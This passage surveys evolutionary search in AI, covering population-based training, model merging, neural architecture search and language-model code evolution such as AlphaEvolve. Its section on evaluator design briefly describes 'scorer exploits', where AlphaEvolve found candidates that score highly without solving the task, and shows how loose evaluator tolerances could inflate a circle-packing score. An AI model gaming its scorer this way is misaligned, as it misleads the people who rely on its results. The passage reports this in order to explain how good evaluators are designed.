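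Doulazmi and colleagues compared population-based training (PBT) with random search on five simulated robots. After 50 million training steps, PBT was ahead of random search or close to it on most of the robots. After a billion steps, it trailed on four of the five. For a two-legged walker, PBT's score barely improved between those two points, from 3,822 to 3,870, while random search's rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

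Waymo had noticed the same problem with what Chen calls "late-bloomers". Its engineers divided the population into niches, so models competed only within their own group. Doulazmi and colleagues also used groups, but selected every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. A slow group could take weights from a faster one without also taking the faster group's low learning rate. The walker then reached 9,545. On these tasks at least, the problem was how often the algorithm selected, and evolutionary search still beat random search once the selection schedule improved.

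### Predicting the settings instead

Cost is harder to fix. Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT worked consistently with 20 to 40 models, while populations of ten or fewer could do poorly. A company training one of the largest language models can't afford to train twenty, and splitting the same computing budget among twenty would leave each with 5%. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) calls even ordinary tuning at full scale prohibitively expensive.

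The usual alternative is to tune small models and predict the right settings for the large one. One approach fits a *scaling law*, a formula that relates the best learning rate to quantities such as model size and amount of data. Another, *hyperparameter transfer*, rewrites the learning rate so that one part of it stays constant as the model grows:

learning rate = η × *n*^(−*a*)

Here *n* is the network's width, *a* comes from theory, and the developer finds η by tuning a small model. As a made-up example, suppose *a* = 1 and the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01. Then η is 0.01 × 256 = 2.56, and the predicted rate at width 8,192 is 2.56 / 8,192 = 0.0003125. The developer trains the larger model once, at that rate.

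According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), hyperparameter transfer works in practice with little loss of performance, although the reasons remain poorly understood. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best learning rate carried over when developers added data by enlarging each batch, but not when they added more training steps. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still lists transfer to longer training runs as a major challenge, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that the standard theory covers increases in model size but does not directly cover increases in data.

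Predicting good settings for large models from small ones removes the need to train a population of large models, but researchers still have to search for good settings on the small ones. The 2025 work on transfer across width, depth and duration used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, for part of this search. CMA-ES samples candidates from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the region where the best candidates fell.

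A schedule found by PBT can also be reused. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) reports that replaying such a schedule can train a new model with little compute, without training another population.

### A return in language-model training

Training a population takes less compute when developers fine-tune smaller language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models trained with PBT against eight independent runs, all using reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool-use tasks. Each method had the same computing budget, 2,112 GPU-hours on most tasks. PBT had a higher average score on all four benchmarks.

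Xu and colleagues also tested a deliberately poor set of initial hyperparameters on one of them, a collection of puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved late in training. The "best model" is the one with the highest validation score.

| Starting settings and method | Average of eight | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 |
| Tuned, PBT | 77.59 | 78.12 |
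| Poor, independent runs | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Poor, PBT | 76.40 | 76.74 |

Developers normally keep only the best model. With well-tuned settings, PBT improved that model by just 0.12 percentage points over independent sampling, though Xu and colleagues report larger differences in the averages on the other benchmarks. With poor settings, PBT saved the whole population from poor results and came within about 1.3 percentage points of the best hand-tuned run. On these puzzles, PBT was mainly useful for replacing the trial runs that Xu and colleagues had needed to tune the settings by hand.

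Under the poor settings, copying models without changing the hyperparameters raised the average from 40.87 to 70.07, because it replaced deteriorating models with better ones. On another benchmark, Xu and colleagues used the population's final settings for eight new independent runs. These beat the original independent runs but did not beat PBT, so PBT's gain did not come only from finding better settings.

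This is promising evidence from models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Xu and colleagues say PBT has been little used in this stage of language-model training. It has been used more in reinforcement learning for games and robots.

### Evolving recipes for merging models

Selection can also act on models that have finished training. *Model merging* combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, without further gradient descent. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to choose how to combine the models.

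The search started with one Japanese language model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same original model. For each model, the merging recipe used one number for how many of its changes from the original to keep and another for how strongly to apply them. CMA-ES therefore had to set only six numbers, although each model had 7 billion weights. It tried 1,000 recipes and scored each merged model on 1,069 mathematics questions in Japanese.

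On 250 separate test questions, the three source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, while the merged model scored 52.0%. The same merging technique with standard settings reached 35.2%, and the best result from fine-tuning a source model on the same 1,069 questions was 43.2%. The merged model improved on its source models because an answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, and merging combined the mathematics models' ability to solve the problems with the Japanese model's command of the language.

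Akiba and colleagues also searched for a path through the layers of two models, allowing the path to skip or repeat layers. This method alone scored 36.4%. Applied after the first method, it raised the score from 52.0% to 55.2%, a gain of eight correct answers out of 250 that could easily be due to chance. It also lowered the average on general Japanese tasks from 70.5 to 66.2.

The comparison with standard settings shows that tuning helps, but another search method might work just as well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next trial, produces competitive merges with far fewer evaluations. Bayesian optimization has the greatest advantage when the recipe consists only of continuous mixing weights, much like the six numbers in Sakana's most successful search. *Model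 Merging* (2026) also identifies repeated evaluation as the largest use of compute in the evolutionary approach. The case for evolution is stronger when the recipe specifies which layers to use and how to arrange them, a problem close to neural architecture search, but that part of Sakana's experiment produced smaller gains.

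## Neural architecture search

Choosing which layers a network has and how they connect is the job of neural architecture search. The *architecture* is this layout, as opposed to the weights that training fills in. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide every such method into three parts:

- The *search space* is the set of designs the method may consider.
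- The *search method* picks which of them to try.
- The *evaluation method* estimates how good a design is, for example by training it fully, training it briefly, or lending it weights from another network.

Only the search method can be evolutionary, but all three affect the result.

Researchers usually fix most of the layout by hand. In the widely used NASNet space, an image classifier is a stack of repeated modules called *cells*, and the search varies only what is inside a cell. Each cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each (mostly small filters that slide across the image) and adds the outputs. A network uses two kinds of cell, and there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in both, though many of these describe the same network.

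### Regularized evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched this space with a simple evolutionary algorithm. With their settings, the algorithm has five steps.

1. Create 100 random designs. Train a small version of each on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, and record its accuracy on images held back from training.
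2. Draw 25 designs at random from this population.
3. Copy the most accurate of the 25 and change one detail, usually by swapping an operation or connecting it to a different earlier result.
4. Train the child from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest design, however good it is, and return to step 2.

The search stops after training 20,000 networks and returns the most accurate design it found, even if it later removed that design from the population. A child inherits its parent's layout but none of its weights, unlike a copy in population-based training.

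Removing the oldest design instead of the worst protects the search from lucky scores. A mediocre design might happen to train unusually well and get a score that no other design beats. It would then have a 22% chance of appearing in each draw of 25, and it would become the parent whenever it appeared. If the algorithm removed only low scorers, this design would produce about 4,400 children over the whole search. Removing it after 100 rounds limits that to about 22. Its layout can last longer only if its descendants also score well when they train from scratch. In small-scale experiments by Real and colleagues, removing the oldest usually gave better results than removing the worst.

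Reinforcement learning was the main rival to evolutionary search at the time. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network to generate descriptions of other networks and rewarded it for the accuracy of the networks it described. Their best design had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than that of the previous best network of a similar kind. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), the search took 800 GPUs three to four weeks.

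Real and colleagues compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times with the same training code and 20,000 networks per run. Each run used 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution was faster in the early stages, and its networks needed less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

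The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, correctly classified 82.8% of photographs in ImageNet, a much larger test. The best design from reinforcement learning scored 82.7%, and the best human design in the comparison scored 81.5%. An enlarged AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9%, a record at the time. People still chose the search space and set the network's final size. They also extended the evolutionary trend by hand to produce AmoebaNet-D, which won a competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

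### Searching with gradient descent

Gradient descent can't normally choose between two operations, because there is nothing halfway between them. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice continuous by applying every candidate operation at once and adding up the results:

output = *a*₁*o*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*o*₂(*x*) + … + *a*₈*o*₈(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *o*₁ to *o*₈ are the candidate operations, and *a*₁ to *a*₈ set how much each operation contributes. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that the search alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights on training data and the *a* values on separate validation data. The developer then keeps the operation with the largest *a* at each position and trains the resulting network from scratch.

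In Li and Talwalkar's tally, DARTS came close to the accuracy of an evolved AmoebaNet with 1/630 of the GPU time. DARTS reached an average error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 in 5 GPU-days, while AmoebaNet reached 2.55% in 3,150 GPU-days. The two methods searched different spaces, so the errors aren't strictly comparable.

Much of that saving came from *weight sharing*, in which all the designs use weights from one large network, so nobody has to train each design separately. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) credit this idea to ENAS, a reinforcement learning method that cut a search from thousands of GPU-days to about one.

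### How random search caught up

New methods easily beat random search because researchers tested so few random designs. The ENAS comparison used one, and the DARTS comparison used 8 on one task and 24 on another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and tested two versions of it.

The early-stopping version trains each random design for one pass through the data, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats the process. It tried more than 300 designs on a language task and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The weight-sharing version trains one large network by activating a different random design at each step. It then uses the shared weights to score thousands of random designs and trains the most promising ones properly.

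The language score in the table is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Perplexity | Image error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as reported with DARTS | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

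Neither version of random search uses inheritance, yet both closed most of the gap to DARTS, and the weight-sharing version scored slightly better than DARTS on the language task. That lead is fragile, because a repeat with different random seeds scored 56.5. Six runs on images gave errors between 2.85% and 3.00%. A human-designed recurrent network with a different output layer scored 54.4 on the language task, better than everything in the table. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced search methods at leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

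Yu and colleagues tested the search method on its own. They ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each, and compared the chosen designs with single random designs from the same space. On the language task, random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1, better than DARTS and NAO and only slightly worse than ENAS. On the image task, the three methods beat the random designs by less than half a percentage point.

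Yu and colleagues then used a collection of 423,624 image networks whose true scores were known. With weight sharing, NAO had a 62% chance of beating random search given the same search budget, DARTS 24% and ENAS 7%. The shared weights ranked the designs badly, with an agreement with the true ranking of 0.195 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When Yu and colleagues let NAO and ENAS use the true scores, their chances of beating random search rose to 92% and 90%.

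This partly explains the poor results, but it is not evidence against regularized evolution, which trained every candidate separately. The weakness of regularized evolution was that it needed a lot of compute.

### A space in which nearly everything works

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, found another reason that search methods are hard to tell apart. They drew 214 random designs from the DARTS search space and fully trained each one on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%.

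A perfect search of those 214 designs would therefore gain only 0.53 percentage points over picking one at random. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with the measured spread of 0.23 points, the best of eight random designs would gain about 0.33 points, more than 60% of the gain from a perfect search. Training the same design with a different random seed changes its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which is enough to reorder the rankings substantially.

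The researchers who defined the search space had already made most of the important design decisions. They chose how the cells fit together and left out layouts they expected to fail. Even when Yang and colleagues replaced the set of operations with a deliberately worse one, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Training had a much larger effect, with longer training, more elaborate image augmentation and similar changes together adding over 3 points. Of eight random designs trained this way, at least one came within 0.25 points of the best published result. Researchers who introduced a new search method together with a better space and better training could easily credit the method with gains that came from the other two.

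Yang and colleagues also compared eight methods with the average random design on five image datasets. Most gained little, and several did worse than random on at least one dataset. NSGANET, the only evolutionary method of the eight, did 0.48% worse than random on CIFAR-10 but between 0.43% and 2.00% better on the other four datasets. Its average gain was the largest of the eight, but still just under 1%. This is weak evidence for evolution because the search spaces also differed, but it shows that the critique was not specific to evolutionary methods.

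*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing new methods with both a single random design, which shows how good the search space is, and the best of many random designs, which shows whether the method improves on random search. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested progressively larger and harder spaces and found realistic tasks where efficient search gave substantial gains over random search. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), also notes that random search does poorly in some large spaces.

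According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search still often matches more structured methods at a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. Researchers testing code evolution have reached a similar conclusion about the importance of the search space.

### Evolving the transformer

Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, in 2017. Two years later, other Google researchers used it as the starting point for an evolutionary search. The resulting model, the Evolved Transformer, translated somewhat better than the original, and its advantage was clearest at small sizes. In 2021, another Google search, which rearranged lower-level operations, produced Primer. Most of Primer's improvement came from two simple changes: squaring the output of ReLU, a common activation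 function, and adding a short convolution inside attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier text.

Neither design replaced the transformer, but developers did adopt some of the ideas. Several of Nvidia's Nemotron language models, for example, use the squared ReLU, which a developer can add in about one line of code without running a search. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen et al., 2024) still describes language-model architectures as largely uniform stacks of identical layers, which developers prefer because they train stably and are easy to scale up.

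### Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron

Puzzle, developed at Nvidia, searches for a more efficient version of a trained model. Bercovich and colleagues started with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each layer could use one of six versions of its attention part and one of nine versions of its feed-forward part (which processes each token separately). The options ranged from keeping the original part to removing it. With 54 combinations per layer, there were 54⁸⁰ complete designs, or about 10¹³⁸.

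Testing even a representative sample of these was impossible, so Puzzle breaks the problem into pieces.

1. Train each alternative part to imitate the original part it would replace.
2. Put one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged model and measure how much the model's predictions change. Also measure the part's speed and memory use on the intended hardware.
3. Assume that the damage from several replacements is the sum of the damage each one does alone. Find the combination that does the least total damage within the limits on speed and memory.
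4. Assemble the chosen parts and train the whole model for a while, so that they adapt to each other.

For step 3, Puzzle uses *mixed-integer programming*, a standard mathematical method for making many yes-or-no choices under numerical limits. In a made-up example, two layers take 10 milliseconds each, and the limit is 16 milliseconds in total. A faster version of either layer takes 6 milliseconds. If replacing layer 1 does 1 unit of damage and replacing layer 2 does 4, the solver replaces layer 1. For the real model, an open-source solver found high-quality solutions within seconds.

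The resulting model, Nemotron-51B, produced up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second per GPU as the original and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Its final training used 45 billion tokens, compared with over 15 trillion for the original. In a blind test, human judges rated the two models about equally. All these results come from Nvidia. The company later used Puzzle on a 405-billion-weight model to produce the base for another public release.

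Puzzle automates architecture search without evolution. It selects among many variants by score, but no design descends from another. It scores each replacement part separately, much like the person who solved the twenty-bit string by testing one bit at a time. This works only because the damage from each part is close enough to additive. If a more efficient part in layer 10 did harm only when layer 40 also had one, the scores for single replacements would not show the harm, and someone would have to test complete designs to find it.

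The search space mattered here too. When Bercovich and colleagues allowed Puzzle only to delete parts, the model scored 75.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 78.4 when Puzzle could choose among more efficient replacements. Both scores are from before the final training.

Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, from 2025, also starts from a trained model and keeps its feed-forward weights fixed. The search determines, in separate steps, which layers should keep full attention, which form of attention that needs less computation the others should use, and how large its components should be. Nvidia's researchers designed a new attention block themselves as part of the process. They report much faster text generation with accuracy similar to that of other small models. The method is not evolutionary either, since it improves one design in planned stages and has no population of parents and offspring.

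Gradient-based search is also used in the same area. *DASH* (2026) applies it to models that mix different kinds of attention, and claims that the search finishes in minutes on a single GPU.

### STAR, LFM2 and ASI-Arch

Liquid AI's STAR is a clear example of evolutionary search. It encodes each architecture as a string of numbers, then mutates and recombines the strings of designs that score well. The score can combine a model's prediction quality with its size or memory use. Liquid AI reports that STAR found designs that matched or beat standard transformers while using much less memory to store the text they had already processed.

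Liquid AI has linked STAR to its LFM2 models, which run on phones and laptops. The search behind LFM2 measured each candidate's speed and memory use on real devices. The selected architecture is simple, with mostly short convolutions and a few attention layers. Random search over the same building blocks might well have found something similar, but testing this would require comparing the two methods using the same amount of compute.

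ASI-Arch, presented in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), uses language models to invent the designs. It works on *linear attention*, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas ordinary attention keeps a record that grows with every token. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes how ASI-Arch divides the work among a "researcher", an "engineer" and an "analyst" in a repeating cycle. In 1,773 experiments, it produced 105 designs that its developers regard as new and state of the art. Some of the design rules also worked in other families of linear attention.

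The developers stress that discoveries kept growing with computing power, "with no saturation in sight". This growth does not by itself show that evolution helped. About 6% of the experiments produced a discovery, and random designs with the same success rate would also yield more discoveries as the number of experiments grew. Showing that inheritance helped would require later designs to improve on earlier ones by more than fresh designs from the same language model would. With so many experiments, some designs may also have qualified as discoveries by chance, which only retraining with new seeds would reveal. The developers left work on the designs' practical efficiency for later, although efficiency is the main reason to want linear attention.

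*ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar search in more detail. The search keeps the 50 highest-scoring designs, draws each new parent from the top 10, and starts with about 150 notes taken from 100 research papers. It also checks that a design does not give the model access to the words it is supposed to predict, since that would produce a high but meaningless score. Selection and inheritance are easy to identify in this search, but the notes supply a great deal of human knowledge before the first experiment.

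### Automation without evolution

Automated architecture search is useful in commercial development, especially when a company has a trained model and a hardware limit to meet. No person could compare 54 options for each of 80 layers, and Nvidia's released models show that leaving those choices to a program can work well. But the program did not need evolution, because once developers had found a way to score the parts separately, a solver could find a good combination directly. This counts against the argument's third premise in this area of AI, since better understanding of the problem removed the reason to use evolution.

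Evolutionary architecture search still has a role, though a smaller one. Regularized evolution beat random search in a careful comparison and matched reinforcement learning, but it lost ground largely because methods that needed less compute performed nearly as well, often in search spaces that left little room for improvement. Evolution still makes sense when designs contain new building blocks or parts that interact strongly, since evaluating these designs requires building and testing the whole network. STAR and ASI-Arch work on problems of this kind, though neither establishes how much evolution contributes to its results.

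Language models may now do some of the work of defining the search space. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that earlier systems mostly used them to mutate or combine designs within an evolutionary search. In the paper's own system, a language model develops a good starting design and lists alternatives for each part. A conventional algorithm, such as regularized evolution, random search or gradient-based search, then searches this limited space.

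## Evolutionary code search with language models

In *code evolution*, every candidate is a program and a language model writes the changes. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Developers have used it and similar systems mostly on problems where a computer can score an answer quickly. One example is packing 26 circles, which may differ in size, into a square with sides of length 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

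### Packing 26 circles

The search starts from a simple program that a person supplies. A made-up example in Python would be:

```
def pack():
    circles = []
    for row in range(6):
        for column in range(6):
            circles.append(((2*column + 1)/12, (2*row + 1)/12, 1/12))
    return circles[:26]
```

Each entry gives a circle's radius and the coordinates of its centre. The program lays out a 6 by 6 grid of equal circles and returns the first 26, so ten places stay empty and the radii add up to 26/12, or about 2.167.

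The evaluator runs the program and checks that there are 26 circles, that each lies inside the square, and that for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii. If any check fails, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the sum of all 26 radii.

Because 26 is one more than 25, a language model might switch to a 5 by 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 and put the last circle in a gap between four others. The middle of the gap is 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.1414 from the four nearest centres, which leaves room for a radius of 0.0414. This change replaces only a few numbers and adds a line of code, but it raises the score to 2.5414.

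The best packings are less regular than this, and nobody could write them down from a simple pattern. But the program can search for a packing instead of containing one. Once it has chosen the centres, finding the best radii is a standard problem that existing software solves almost instantly. A later version could therefore shift the centres slightly, recompute the radii and keep any shift that improves the packing. Evolution would then act on a search procedure that outputs the packing.

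Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps.

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier programs.
2. Build a prompt from the parent, several other stored programs, their scores and a description of the problem.
3. Have a language model write a change, usually as a list of passages to replace, and apply it to the parent. The new program is a *proposal*.
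4. Run the proposal and score it.
5. Store it in the archive and return to step 1.

The *harness*, the software around the language model, runs this loop and can process many proposals at once. AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to produce many ideas and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) to produce occasional better ideas. It can test proposals on easy cases first, so that broken programs waste little computing time. The user marks which parts of the code the model may change, and can add equations or whole research papers to the prompt.

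### Islands and MAP-Elites

If step 1 always chose the program with the highest score, the archive would soon fill with close variants of that program. In the circle problem, a rough first attempt at moving the centres might score 2.4, below the grid's 2.5414. A search that dropped the rough attempt would keep refining a grid that has little room for improvement.

*Islands* are groups within the population that evolve separately. All the programs in a prompt, including the parents, come from the same island. Every so often, the harness copies a few of the best programs from one island to another. One island can keep improving grids while another develops a procedure for moving centres, and a good idea can still spread. The islands would behave like one population if the harness copied programs after every step, and would be separate runs if it never copied any.

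*MAP-Elites* instead sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the best program of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. Suppose the best short program scores 2.5414 and the best long one scores 2.60. A new short program that scores 2.55 replaces the old short one, even though it scores lower than the long one.

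Both methods preserve diversity by limiting which programs compete with each other, much as Waymo's niches did in population-based training. Diversity is especially useful here because each prompt contains several programs, and the model can combine their ideas. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source, island-based system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's private code.

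### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in 2023. It became known for its work on *cap sets*, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each card has four features with three possible values each, and three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when there are more features, and FunSearch found larger ones than were previously known.

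FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and left the rest of the program fixed. According to Novikov and colleagues, it needed millions of samples from small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from better models. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a step from single functions to entire codebases.

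Evolving programs to arrange circles takes far more computation per candidate than moving the circles directly, because it requires calls to a language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, estimate that code evolution often tries thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than ordinary local search. One reason it can still find better solutions is that short programs can often generate elegant mathematical objects, but often can't generate the messy arrangements in which local search gets stuck.

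To find objects that have no short description, Georgiev and colleagues use what they call *search mode*. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, so one compute-intensive model call leads to millions of trials that each take little compute. The program can also start from the best object found so far. In a packing problem, this favours programs that greatly improve a poor packing early in the run and programs that fine-tune a good one later.

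### Mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles the 4 by 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

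AlphaEvolve started with a program that used gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. Over 15 changes, the language models replaced the program's optimizer and added noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution toward whole or half values. Evolution therefore improved a program that runs gradient descent rather than competing with gradient descent. The evaluator also gave partial credit by scoring programs on both the fewest multiplications they found and how many random starts reached that number.

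Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the best known method on 38, beat it on 14 and fell short on two, both shown in the table.

| Problem | Goal | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications, 4×4 by 4×4 | Lower | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications, 3×4 by 4×7 | Lower | 66 | 63 |
| Multiplications, 4×4 by 4×9 | Lower | 104 | 108 |
| Multiplications, 6×6 by 6×6 | Lower | 153 | 156 |
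| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a hexagon that holds 12 unit hexagons | Lower | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| Sum of radii, 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.6358 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

The developers also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements are tiny, including the one for circles, which is less than a tenth of a percent. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems and advised on how to formulate them. For some matrix sizes, the developers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

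### Turning evolution off

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. Without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes, and the system did worse on both problems. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both. Results on matrix multiplication were also worse when the system used only a small model, evolved only one function, or no longer let the model improve its own instructions.

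This is good evidence that inheritance helped. Inheritance makes particular sense for matrix multiplication, where the winning program needed 15 successive changes. Without it, a model would have to make them all at once. But the evidence comes from AlphaEvolve's developers, who tested two problems with three runs for each setting. Turning evolution off also stopped the model from seeing earlier attempts and their scores, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of keeping good code from the benefit of seeing what had failed.

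The experiment provides no evidence that islands or MAP-Elites help, because every version used either the full archive or no archive at all. A simple hill climber would also have built on earlier successes, and outside groups have sometimes matched elaborate evolutionary systems with simpler methods.

### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and found a better one in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

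A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians look for small ones in spaces with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve had to write a single construction that worked for many space sizes, and it found a three-dimensional Kakeya set slightly smaller than any described before. Deep Think, a reasoning system, proved a formula for the set's size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

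Hints made a surprisingly large difference in a related problem, where the goal is to leave as many points as possible out of a *Nikodym set* in a *q* by *q* grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out roughly *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, it soon found constructions that did so. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about 1.03 million. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction, and the mathematicians simplified its approach and got a better result by hand.

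*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts in a problem's field always got much better results than other users did. It also found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer the system toward valid solutions. Those months are hard to reconcile with a few hours of preparation, unless most of the work begins after the first run.

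Some of this work goes into designing the evaluator. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses. AlphaEvolve also found *scorer exploits*, candidates that earn a high score without doing the intended task. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by checking only certain points, the function can be negative between them.

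Even the circle problem has this weakness. Evaluators often allow tiny errors because computers round numbers. If this problem's evaluator allowed any two circles to overlap by 0.0002 and any circle to extend 0.0001 outside the square, every radius could grow by 0.0001. The sum of the radii would then grow by 0.0026, more than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the record.

Georgiev and colleagues also compared an expensive language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but could still beat the published record for a few dollars. It never found the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one. They suggest that the weaker model's ideas are worse on average but add variety.

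They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that mathematicians could have reached by combining standard ideas, given enough time. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Ramsey numbers

The Ramsey number R(4, 20) is the smallest number of guests at which every party must include either four people who all know each other or 20 people who are all strangers. Nobody knows its exact value. An example of a party of 236 guests with neither group would prove that it is at least 237. Mathematicians draw such a party as a graph, with a point for each guest and a line between any two who know each other.

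*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. Most rose by one, and R(4, 20) rose from 234 to 237. A single method produced all the search programs, whereas earlier records mostly came from programs that people wrote for a few cases at a time.

People wrote that method, including its scoring rule. A valid graph scored its number of vertices, doubled if it matched the record and quadrupled if it beat the record. For R(4, 20), the record graph had 233 vertices, so a graph with 232 scored 232, one with 233 scored 466, and one with 234 scored 936. To reward progress before the next valid graph appeared, the rule also gave a program a bonus of up to half a point for submitting a larger graph that broke the rules only rarely.

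The evolved programs were less general than the method, since each seemed to work only for its own Ramsey number, even when given a reasonably long running time on others. For R(4, 13), the program started from the same algebraic graphs earlier researchers had used. For the two easiest cases, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model wrote out the known answer from memory.

Five months later, a person beat the new bound for R(4, 20) by a wide margin. In *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, Yu (2026) placed 251 points on a circle and joined two points whenever the distance between them, counted in steps around the circle, was on a chosen list. This made the search far smaller, because 251 points have 31,375 possible lines between them but only 125 possible distances. Yu used number theory to sort the distances into five classes of 25 and searched only within pairs of classes. A random search and simulated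 annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the result worse, found a suitable list of 32 distances. An exact program confirmed in about 1.5 seconds that the graph contains no 20 points that are all unconnected to one another.

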